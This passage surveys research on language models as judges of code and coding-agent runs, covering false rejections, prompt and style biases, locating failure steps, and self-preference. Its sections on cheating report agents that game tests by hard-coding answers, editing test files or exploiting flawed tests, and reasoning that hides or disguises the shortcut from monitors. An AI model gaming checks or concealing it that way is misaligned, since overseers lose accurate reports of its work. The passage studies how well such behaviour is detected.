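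In another test, Crupi and colleagues took correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted and planted a bug in each. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. GPT-4-turbo did much better here than on the mistakes that models had made themselves, half of which it had accepted in Java. Planted bugs may simply be easier to spot. (The selection also helped, because these were functions that both judges had already assessed correctly.)

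The experiment also tested whether judges favored their own code. GPT-4-turbo overestimated its own success rate in Java by 41 points, more than it did for any other model. The difference was statistically significant but negligible by the study's measure of effect size. GPT-3.5-turbo and the three more reliable open judges did not overestimate their own code more than other models' code. These four judges also did not overestimate GPT-4-turbo's code unusually, which counts against the explanation that its mistakes were subtler than other models'.

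Crupi and colleagues found that all the judges underestimated human-written code, but they kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests. Every human-written function therefore counted as correct, and a judge could not overestimate it. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. But the human solutions covered every problem, including those too hard for the models, and judges are worse at recognising correct answers to hard problems. The higher rejection rate may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than a reaction to human style.

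### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking a judge to explain its verdict made it reject more correct code. They gave five models correct and buggy versions of programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three sets of short Python problems. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

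On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and repair. Its wrong acceptances fell from 2.4% to zero. Not every model followed this pattern; Mistral-Small, for example, rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs when it had to explain but not repair. In almost half of the wrong rejections that came with explanations, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the judge added a requirement that wasn't in the task.

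In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked whether the programs labeled correct really were. The audit first ran these programs against stronger tests where such tests existed.

| Judges and labels | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, explain and fix |
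|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels corrected further | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The original labels were seriously flawed because the MBPP test files defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Even after the audit, 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct failed on valid inputs. For 29 of the 39 newly confirmed defects in one batch, at least one judge had rejected the program and named the actual defect.

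The last row of the table probably understates the problem a little, because the search for hidden defects concentrated on programs that judges had rejected. Removing those programs lowers the measured rate of wrong rejections, while any defective programs that the judges accepted still count as correct. (The audited rows also include Java programs, so the labels are not the only difference from the rows above.)

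As in the original experiment, all six newer models rejected more correct code when they had to explain and repair it. The proportional increase was similar, at 1.37 to 1.51 times the verdict-only rate, depending on the scoring, compared with 1.45 in the original. But the absolute increase in wrong rejections was much smaller, at 5.4 and 2.2 points compared with 18.8. For a policy with a true success rate of 0.40, the original increase would lower the judged rate by 7.5 points, while the newer increases would lower it by about 2 points and 1 point.

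The choice of judge now matters more than the choice between these prompts. When the judges gave only a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs on the audited labels, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Stronger models did better than weaker ones from the same developer. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

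Stronger judges did not always have a low rate of wrong rejections. A coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 18.2% of the correct HumanEval programs, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 16.8%. The agent was allowed to run code, but in 168 of the 171 runs in which it issued commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own repaired version and tested only that, which could not show whether the original worked. Giving the six ordinary judges the results of running the task's own examples reduced wrong rejections by only 1.5 points.

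The newer judges accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt, compared with 35% to 50% for GPT-4-turbo. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the newer one used short functions, mostly with planted bugs, while GPT-4-turbo judged mistakes that coding models had made naturally. Judges may therefore miss more than 1% of a small policy's own failures, and long agent runs add further difficulties.

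### Judging one program or comparing two

Most of CodeJudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two programs. Measuring a success rate requires a separate verdict on each program, and Jiang and colleagues found that judges were worse at giving these. When ten open judges scored solutions from 1 to 5, they gave the correct and incorrect solution the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs.

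When QwQ-32B scored solutions separately, it scored the correct one higher in 46.1% of pairs, the incorrect one higher in 7.3%, and tied them in 46.6%. Breaking the ties at random would give an accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when QwQ saw both solutions together. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B are 64.1% and 74.9%. Seeing both solutions probably helps because the judge can focus on where they differ. A developer who wants a success rate can't rely on comparing pairs, since most rollouts don't come with another version known to be right or wrong.

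In CodeJudgeBench, too, moving the correct program from one position to the other changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second program. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first when comparing solutions but second when comparing repairs, so a correction for order that works on one kind of task may fail on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was the least affected.

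### Comments, style and the wording of the prompt

Comments and explanations can make a judge slightly more accurate. In CodeJudgeBench, the judges' average accuracy was 69.3% when Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from the code, 70.3% with the comments, and 71.4% with the coding model's whole reply. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the whole reply than with the code alone.

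But the same text can mislead a judge, because the policy's description of its work may be wrong. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* found that judges were more likely to reject a program when its comments described a different task, even though the code was unchanged. As mentioned earlier, judges also accepted more programs when variable names were longer, an effect that began at two characters and grew with length. These effects appeared in all five programming languages tested, and attempts to reduce them did not eliminate them. When Crupi and colleagues rewrote correct programs without changing their behaviour, for example by replacing a *for* loop with a *while* loop, GPT-4-turbo reversed its earlier acceptance in 21% of Java cases and 36% of Python cases, though some of these reversals could be random error.

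Zhao and colleagues changed only the judge's instructions. They used pairs from CodeJudgeBench and added a one-line description of each answer to the prompt, such as a note that the first answer was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The notes had no connection to which answer was correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open judge, was strongly affected when it compared solutions:

| Description of the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the second answer is correct |
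|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| A refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

The judge favored answers labeled "refined" and disfavored those labeled "detailed". Testing the "refined" note only on pairs with the correct answer first would make it look as if the note improved the judge's accuracy by 9 points. The effects were usually larger on hard pairs, where the judge had less other information to rely on.

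Such notes also affected a stronger closed GPT model. Its accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note said that the first answer, which was correct, included rich formatting and engaging trivia.

### Judges and developers

Judges of code quality can be checked against developers' own choices instead of test results. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 judges with the choices developers made while working, in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They used 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completions in an editor, answers in a chat, and edits that a developer had requested.

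The best judge in each setting agreed with the developer on 68.1% of completions, 67.4% of chat answers and 56.1% of edits, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures overstate agreement because they exclude pairs on which the judge changed its choice when the order changed. The best chat judge, Atla Selene 1, gave a valid and consistent choice on only about 36% of the pairs.

Developers don't always agree with one another either. Mittal and colleagues had other people review 30 pairs in each setting, and the majority of reviewers matched the original developer on 25 completions, 21 chat answers and 20 edits. With so few pairs, the agreement rates have margins of error of 13 to 17 percentage points. The reviewers' advantage is clearest for completions and much less certain for edits and chat.

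To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues had a model compare the two answers in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then estimated how strongly each criterion predicted each group's choices. Eight criteria had significantly different weights for the two groups. For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was functionally and logically right, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. Judges also gave less weight to clarity in edits. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem.

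The extra weight on function isn't a problem when a judge only has to decide whether code is correct. The differences matter more when the rubric includes readability or the quality of an explanation, because a policy could raise its score by writing longer explanations that developers don't want.

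## Judging whole runs of a coding agent

A judge that reads a whole rollout has to assess whether the final program is correct, find the errors among dozens of commands, outputs and changes of plan, and work out which errors did any harm. Sometimes it also has to infer what the agent intended.

In the login example, the policy viewed the shared function in its second step, edited only the form, passed both tests and left the mobile app vulnerable. A judge could reasonably locate the error at the step where the policy saw the shared function and moved on, at the edit, or at the submission. If the policy had also mistyped a command and corrected it one step later, that would be a harmless error. If its summary claimed that every login route was now safe, the judge would have to decide whether the policy had overlooked the shared function or knowingly left it out of the summary.

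Annotating one run by hand takes about two hours on SWE-bench, the parent set of SWE-bench Verified, according to an estimate cited in *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore use model judges to label runs for debugging and training rewards, often without checking whether the labels are right.

### Measuring where a run went wrong

Researchers usually check a judge's account of a failure against a person's, but both are opinions formed by reading the run afterwards. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the failure directly by restarting the agent partway through its failed runs and counting how often it still succeeded.

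The policy was Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, limited to 100 steps per run. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, took 61 steps on average and succeeded in 68% of attempts. Most of the tasks were no use for the experiment, because the model solved 77 every time and 28 never. If the model always fails a task, no single step can have lowered its chance of success much. Shen and colleagues took their failed runs from the 21 tasks that the model had solved between two and six times.

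To restart a run from step 20, for example, Shen and colleagues opened a fresh copy of the task's environment, repeated the first 20 recorded commands, and checked that the outputs and file changes matched the original. About a quarter of the runs failed this check, mostly because a command printed something random, and they dropped those runs. For the rest, they gave the agent the recorded conversation up to step 20 and let it continue, with new random sampling, for up to the 80 steps it had left. They graded the result with the benchmark's own tests.

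The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of the *prefix value*, written *V*(*t*). This is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step *t* with its remaining steps. The loss at step *t* is then

loss(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*)

In a failed run, the agent's chance of success starts at the model's success rate on the task and ends at zero. If the model solves the task half the time, the drops in that chance minus any gains add up to 0.5. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. They also looked for a point of no return, the earliest step from which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

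The measurements took a lot of computing. Shen and colleagues ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), narrowed the intervals with large losses, and ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest loss. The 47 failed runs needed 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 each.

One of these runs concerned a spacing bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. After step 5, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6 it searched for a file, which was harmless in itself, but it did so because it had blamed the wrong part of the code. After that step it succeeded in none of 32. Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

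In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the agent's chances of success fell gradually over several steps. In the other 17, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. In about four in five decisive steps, the agent only read something.

### How the judges' labels compare

The four main judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.5 and o3, all from OpenAI. Each read the task and the entire run, then named the step with the earliest error or answered that there was none. The prompt defined an error as a thought or action that was wrong given the information the agent had at the time and that contributed directly to a wrong outcome. Shen and colleagues mixed in ten successful runs and did not show the judges which runs had succeeded.

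| Judge | Same answer in three passes | "No mistake" on failed runs | Labels at the decisive step | Labels where the success rate did not fall | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 47 | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |

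The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so a developer who used both would have learned little more than from using one. Agreement was much lower for the other pairs. GPT-5.5 and o3 matched on 21 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol and o3 on only 9. Some of this disagreement is random error, since o3 often gave a different answer when it judged the same run again.

Only 7 of the 162 labels (about 4%) fell on the decisive step, or within the short interval containing it when the measurements could not identify the exact step. Another 67 came earlier and 88 came later, including 43 after the point of no return.

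The 4% figure makes the judges look worse than they are, because the decisive step is hard to measure. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it identified the exact step in only 28% of cases and came within three steps in 47%. A judge that always named the true decisive step might therefore match the measured one only about a quarter of the time. The GPT-6 judges' labels were also within three steps of the decisive step in 32% of the failed runs, compared with 11% for the older GPT-5.5 and 4% for the older o3, though the GPT-6 judges were still usually wrong.

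A more direct check is whether the agent's chances fell at the step the judge marked. Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations on each side of these steps. They measured no fall at 107 of the 162 labels (66%) and a fall of 20 points or more at only 9. This result doesn't depend on finding the decisive step, but it is still noisy. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 30% to 20% would fail to show up about a third of the time, so some of the 107 labels probably do mark small losses.

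The judges seem to mark the step where a mistake becomes visible. About 31% of their labels were on edits, while edits made up only 6% of decisive steps. In a run on the Requests library, the agent decided at step 24 that a security change in Python explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. Its success rate fell at step 25, from 6 in 16 to 2 in 24. The GPT-6 judges marked step 24, one step early. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, where the agent applied its mistaken fix and the run could no longer recover.

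Another possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the value of a prefix depends on which policy continues the run. Qwen3.6-27B might never recover from a wrong turn that a stronger model would detect two steps later, and the transcript given to the judge doesn't show which mistakes this policy can recover from.

Human labels were not much better. A person with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs, and 2 of the 23 resulting labels fell on the decisive step. Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chance of success before and after ten of the steps this person labelled, and found no drop at five of them. A judge could therefore agree closely with human labels and still miss the decisive step.

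Agreement among judges was also unreliable as a guide. Shen and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing a step, including simple rules such as picking the first edit. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, ranked first for agreement with other judges' labels but fourth for how much of the agent's loss occurred near the step it chose.

### Mistakes in successful runs

The GPT-6 judges flagged an error in 46 of the 47 failed runs but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones, so their labels are nearly useless for telling failures from successes. Their Youden's *J*, here the share of failed runs flagged minus the share of successful runs flagged, is 0.18. The older judges missed more failures but separated the two groups better, with a *J* of 0.37 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for o3.

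Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model that solved 34% of its attempts. The labels were about as poorly placed as before. Of 217 labels on 60 failed runs, 14 fell on the decisive step, and at 63% of the labelled steps the success rate did not drop. The GPT-6 judges flagged 59 of the 60 failed runs and all 10 successful ones, so their flags no longer distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

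Shen and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent's successful runs look more like failures, which may be true, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 went from flagging four successful runs to three, and o3 flagged three both times. With only ten successful runs per policy, the GPT-6 judges' difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance. The 95% interval for their rate on the stronger policy is about 49% to 94%.

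A flag on a successful run isn't necessarily wrong, either. The agent may have made a real mistake and recovered from it, or the tests may have missed a fault in the final code. By the prompt's wording, a run with the right outcome should contain no error, but the judges did not know the outcome. Shen and colleagues write that the agent's chances of success never dropped in these runs, but they restarted the agent only from failed runs, so they did not measure this.

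Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none of the same ten successful runs, and the human annotator flagged one. Both read the runs as static pages, in random order, and had to record their confidence and any alternative candidates. The OpenAI judges received each run as one long prompt. The difference between Claude and the OpenAI judges could therefore come from the model, the presentation or both. Running a GPT-6 judge on the static pages would help to separate these effects.

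Claude reported no mistake in 11 of the 30 failed runs it read, but this caution did not help it find the decisive step. Only one of its 19 labels marked that step. Shen and colleagues could check 12 of the labels, and the agent's chances of success did not fall at 9 of them.

### Restarting a run where the judge points

If a judge could tell where a run went wrong, a developer could abandon the run there and spend the remaining steps on a fresh attempt. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of such restarts on the tasks in their study. Without restarts, Qwen3.6-27B's expected success rate was 44%. It rose to 57% with a restart as soon as a fresh attempt was at least 10 points better than continuing, based on the measured values. It fell to between 36% and 41% with a restart at the point where a judge labeled the run as having gone wrong.

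They also ran some of these restarts. The 240 fresh attempts from the restart points chosen by measurement succeeded 39% of the time, while continuing the original runs from the same points would have succeeded 26%.

The poor result for the GPT-6 judges depends on the ten successful runs. On failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label gave an expected success rate of 32%, compared with 29% for the measured restart points, partly because the judge triggered a restart in 46 runs and the measurements in only 30. The judge lost this advantage because it also restarted runs that would have succeeded. The calculation used the judge's false-alarm rate on those ten runs but set the measured method's rate to zero, because Shen and colleagues had no measurements for successful runs. A better estimate of the false-alarm rate could change the comparison considerably.

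### Whether the judge's explanation is right

A developer often wants to know which step was wrong and why. Counsel is a set of 1,131 critiques that judge models wrote about individual steps, each rated by humans. The runs came from DA-Code, a set of data-science programming tasks on which Qwen3-235B was the agent, and from a benchmark that simulates customer service. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B itself. These open models are roughly similar in strength, so Counsel does not pair a small agent with a much stronger judge.

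Each judge read one step at a time and saw only what had happened before it. If it found an error, it wrote a short critique. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then rated the critiques with the whole run in front of them. They could call a critique spot on, say that it had the right location but poor reasoning, or say that the judge should not have flagged the step. On 15 runs that all three rated, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78. (This measure resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.)

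Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge reached about 88% agreement with the raters on location and 65% on reasoning. Their published counts give somewhat lower figures for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 84% and 58% over both benchmarks. The counts for coding alone are small:

| Judge | Critiques of coding steps | Right location | Right location and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
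| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 55 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 28 | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44 | 77% | 43% |

In 15 of its 55 critiques, even the best judge in this table found a real error but explained it poorly. Poor explanations matter little to a developer who only counts flagged steps, but they could mislead one who uses the critiques to repair the agent. A judge's record in one kind of work also didn't carry over to another. Qwen3-235B's critiques were spot on 43% of the time for coding and 63% for customer service.

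These percentages measure *precision*, the share of flagged errors that are real. They don't measure *recall*, the share of real errors that the judge flags, because the raters assessed only steps that some judge had flagged. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort correctly located 48 errors in the coding runs. That would be 80% of the errors if the agent made 60 in total, but only 10% if it made 480, and the judge's precision would be 87% in both cases. Pisupati and colleagues chose this design to save time, since looking for errors that no judge had flagged would have meant annotating every run from scratch.

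The judges' ratings can be compared because all the judges read the same runs. GPT-OSS-120B located 48 coding errors at high effort, while Qwen3-235B located 34. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, therefore had higher recall, although nobody knows how many errors both missed.

Judges in Counsel found the right location about three-quarters of the time, while those in Shen and colleagues' experiment almost never did, but they were answering different questions. Counsel counted a location as right if the step contained an error, and its prompt told the judges to flag any error, including repeated or unnecessary actions. A run can contain many such steps, and most of them may have no effect on whether the agent succeeds. The raters had also read the judge's critique before they decided, so a persuasive critique could have swayed them.

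### Putting a name to the behaviour

Developers also use judges to sort failures into types, to learn what a policy tends to get wrong. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, tested how consistently judges do this. Four models received a bug report, the correct fix and an agent's response. They had to find the first step in the agent's plan that departed from the fix and classify the departure. The categories were naming the wrong file or function, finding the right place but doing the wrong thing there, misunderstanding how parts of the code depended on one another, and not departing from the fix at all.

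The judges barely agreed, with average kappas between 0.12 and 0.16, and agreement between models from different families was below 0.05. GPT-4o put 38% of responses in the "right place, wrong operation" category, while Qwen 2.5 72B put 17% there. Part of that gap could come from the samples, because GPT-4o classified 286 responses and Qwen only 87. Switching judges could give a developer quite a different account of a policy's weaknesses.

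All four judges date from 2024, and the categories are hard to tell apart even for a careful reader, so current models with clearer categories might agree much more. But newer models did poorly on a related task. Oderinwale asked judges to find runs that matched an exact description, such as runs in which the agent read a certain number of files or never took a particular action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.28 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.15. A short program can identify these runs exactly from the log, so this task doesn't need a judge.

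### Whether the agent cheated

Judges have done better at deciding whether a run involved cheating, at least when they had good evidence. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier agents small machine-learning tasks where a shortcut could raise the public score but would not work on new data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged 1,258 runs. They saw the agent's actions, final code, and scores on the public test and a hidden one, and decided whether the improvement was illegitimate.

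The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.872. GLM-5.2, a judge from a third developer, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% and with Claude on 93.5%. But the hidden scores made judging much easier, because a judge hardly needs to read the run when an agent's public score is excellent and its hidden score is terrible. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat the match between verdicts and score gaps as a check on consistency, not as independent proof that the verdicts are right.

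Agreement was far lower on one of the three task families. Its correct answers were random, so no honest method could beat 50% on new data except by luck. The judges had to decide how far above 50% a score could be before luck no longer explained it, and they chose different thresholds. Claude labelled 11.7% of the runs as cheating and GPT-5.4 labelled 21.0%. They still agreed on 86.4% of runs, but two judges labelling at random at those rates would agree on about 72%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52.

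The judges also had to read more of the run in this family of tasks. Whenever both found cheating, the evidence was in the agent's sequence of actions and wasn't clear from the final code alone. The steps they cited spanned a median of 52% of the run, compared with 31% across all the tasks.

The judges disagreed more about some policies than others. On the random-answer tasks, the Claude judge found cheating in 4 of GPT-5.4's 60 runs and the GPT judge found it in 6. For Gemini 3 Flash's runs, the counts were 8 and 20, so its reported cheating rate on these tasks could be 13% or 33%, depending on the judge.

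Prasad and colleagues compared the judges with human annotations on a small set of deliberately difficult runs. After they removed the unclear cases, each judge matched the human on 19 of 25. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 annotated runs, and the human disagreed with both on 5 of those. The sample is too small and unusual to estimate overall accuracy, but it shows that two judges from different developers can make the same mistake.

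In Prasad and colleagues' benchmark, the judges saw the hidden test scores as part of their evidence. *EvilGenie* (2025) instead compared LLM judges, held-out tests and human review as separate ways to detect cheating. Its agents solved programming problems and could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. The LLM judges were very good at detecting clear-cut cheating, and held-out tests added little to what they found. Ambiguous cases were harder, which fits the low agreement on the random-answer tasks.

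### Whether the agent admitted it

A verdict of cheating doesn't show what the agent understood or intended. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges labelled as cheating. It labelled 42.7% of these runs as cases where the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method, and 16.6% as cases where the agent openly questioned whether its approach was valid but submitted the work anyway. Prasad and colleagues checked these labels for internal consistency but not against human readers, so the labels' accuracy is unknown.

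Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, on hard programming problems with a flawed testing program, and the model learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. It wrote out some reasoning before each program, and they wanted to know how often this reasoning disclosed the shortcut.

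Hu and colleagues detected the cheating without relying on a judge. They counted a submission only if it contained a known shortcut, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter evaluation. In a later part of the study, they inspected 400 submissions that met these conditions, and all 400 were genuine cases of cheating. They gave the judge the reasoning and the code, told it that the code cheated, and had it classify the reasoning as acknowledging the shortcut, hiding it or disguising it as something legitimate. They count the last two categories as deceptive.

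| Rater | Labelled deceptive | Cohen's kappa with the human | Agreement with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 24.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.1% | 0.829 | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% | 0.739 | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 0.699 | 87.3% |

The three models labelled the same 491 rollouts, and the human labelled a random 150 of them without seeing the models' answers. Agreement was high by the standards of the other experiments here, and all three models gave the same label to 92.3% of the rollouts. But every model found more deception than the human did. The agreement figures for the 150 shared rollouts imply that nearly all the disagreements ran in that direction, with the model labelling the reasoning deceptive and the human not. Averaging the three judges would not remove a bias that they share. (With only one human annotator, it's also possible that this person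 was unusually forgiving.)

The judges already knew that the code cheated and which shortcut it used, so their task was easier than that of a developer monitoring an agent in practice. The results don't show how often the judges would notice the shortcut on their own.

"Deceptive" is also a strong word for what the label records. In nearly all of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's deceptive cases, the reasoning didn't mention the shortcut, and it disguised the shortcut as something else in only 0.8% of rollouts. An omission like this could reflect an intention to conceal, or the model could have learned to write routine-sounding reasoning that has little to do with the code that follows, and the judge sees the same text in both cases.

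Hu and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, with the same prompt, to judge three other small models that they had trained in the same way. Claude labelled 30.2% of the cheating rollouts deceptive for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 99.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Gemma-3-12B. These rates vary far more between policies than between judges. However, only the labels for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B have been checked against a human's, and Claude's errors could differ on the other models' reasoning.

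## Whether judges favour their own output

Developers often pick a judge from another company because they expect a model to favour its own output. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. The difficult part of this definition is "equally good", because a judge can choose its own code often, or overrate it badly, without self-preference.

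### Three ways to look biased

Suppose two models, J and K, write programs for the same 100 tasks, and J then judges all the programs.

J may prefer its own programs to K's because they are correct more often. If only J's program is correct on 40 tasks and only K's is correct on 10, a perfect judge would choose J's program in 40 of those 50 cases. J could therefore choose its own program 80% of the time without making an error.

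J may also be lenient to every model. Suppose J and K each solve half the tasks, and J accepts all the correct programs and 40% of the incorrect ones. J then gives both itself and K a success rate of 70%, which is 20 points too high. This kind of leniency probably explains some of GPT-4-turbo's overestimate of its own Java code, since it overestimated the small open coders too.

Finally, J may choose its own wrong program because it is guessing. Suppose there are 20 tasks on which K's program is correct and J's is wrong. J failed these tasks, so it may not be able to tell which program is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own program about 10 times, and a researcher who counts those choices will report a 50% rate of unjustified self-preference, even though J would have chosen anyone's wrong program equally often.

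If J chose its own wrong program in 14 of the 20 cases but a similar wrong program from a third model in only 10, that would be real self-preference.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Tests and answer keys show when the judge's own output really is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used them to separate justified from harmful self-preference. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and the short Python problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stronger tests. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. The prompt didn't say which model had written each answer, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. It could choose either answer or declare a tie, without writing out any reasoning.

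The informative pairs are those with exactly one correct answer. Among these, the justified share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one. The harmful rate covers only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, and is the proportion of them in which the judge chose it anyway. For code, the results for seven of the judges were:

| Judge | Chose the correct program | Justified share of votes for itself | Chose its own wrong program over a correct one |
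|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 77% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77% | 85% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 49% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 60% | 87% | 40% |

Across the 11 models, those that wrote better code were also better judges of code, with a correlation of 0.90. They also voted for their own output more often, but Chen and colleagues conclude that most of this preference was legitimate.

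The justified share is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, though, because it depends heavily on the opponent. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 98% against the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B and 40% against GPT-4o. A judge that always chose its own program would have a justified share of 90% if that program was the correct one in 90% of the pairs. The share would therefore rise with coding ability even among completely biased judges.

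The harmful rate doesn't have this problem, and it was high. In mathematics it also rose with model ability, reaching 86% for Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues infer that stronger models are wrong less often but more biased when they are wrong. The trend was much weaker for code, as the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models show.

### Comparing the judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

The harmful rate covers only tasks that the judge failed, so it can't distinguish bias from guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took a pair consisting of the judge's wrong answer and another model's correct one, replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, and asked the judge again. The self-preference is then

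excess = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

with both wrong answers facing the same correct one. If several other models had failed the task, they averaged over them. A judge that guesses has an excess of zero, however often it votes for itself. (For tasks without an answer key, such as translation and summarising, other models decided which answer was worse.)

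Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 51% of the earlier findings, each the result for one judge on one dataset, stayed statistically significant. The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. In some cases it reversed the result. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had voted for their own inferior news summaries about half the time, but they voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

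For code, the 11 judges gave their own wrong programs an average 33% chance of a vote, compared with about 28% for other models' wrong programs. These are average vote probabilities, so they aren't comparable with the shares of verdicts in the table above. The remaining excess averaged between 4 and 5 points and was statistically significant for seven judges, ranging from 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B to 10 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Before the control, Qwen2.5-72B had looked like one of the least biased judges of code.

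The excess was generally largest for the larger models, and it reached 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B on multiple-choice questions. This could be real self-preference, perhaps because a judge's own writing style is more familiar to it. But the same pattern would appear if the other models' wrong answers were less convincing than the judge's own. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch weaker models' mistakes more easily, and the models that fail the same task as a strong judge will often be weaker than the judge.

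Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis, once using only models of similar ability to the judge and once using only wrong answers that matched the judge's. Both results were consistent with the main one but had more statistical uncertainty. The samples were already small for the strongest judges because they rarely fail. Qwen2.5-72B's results are based on 45 examples for code and 20 for mathematics.

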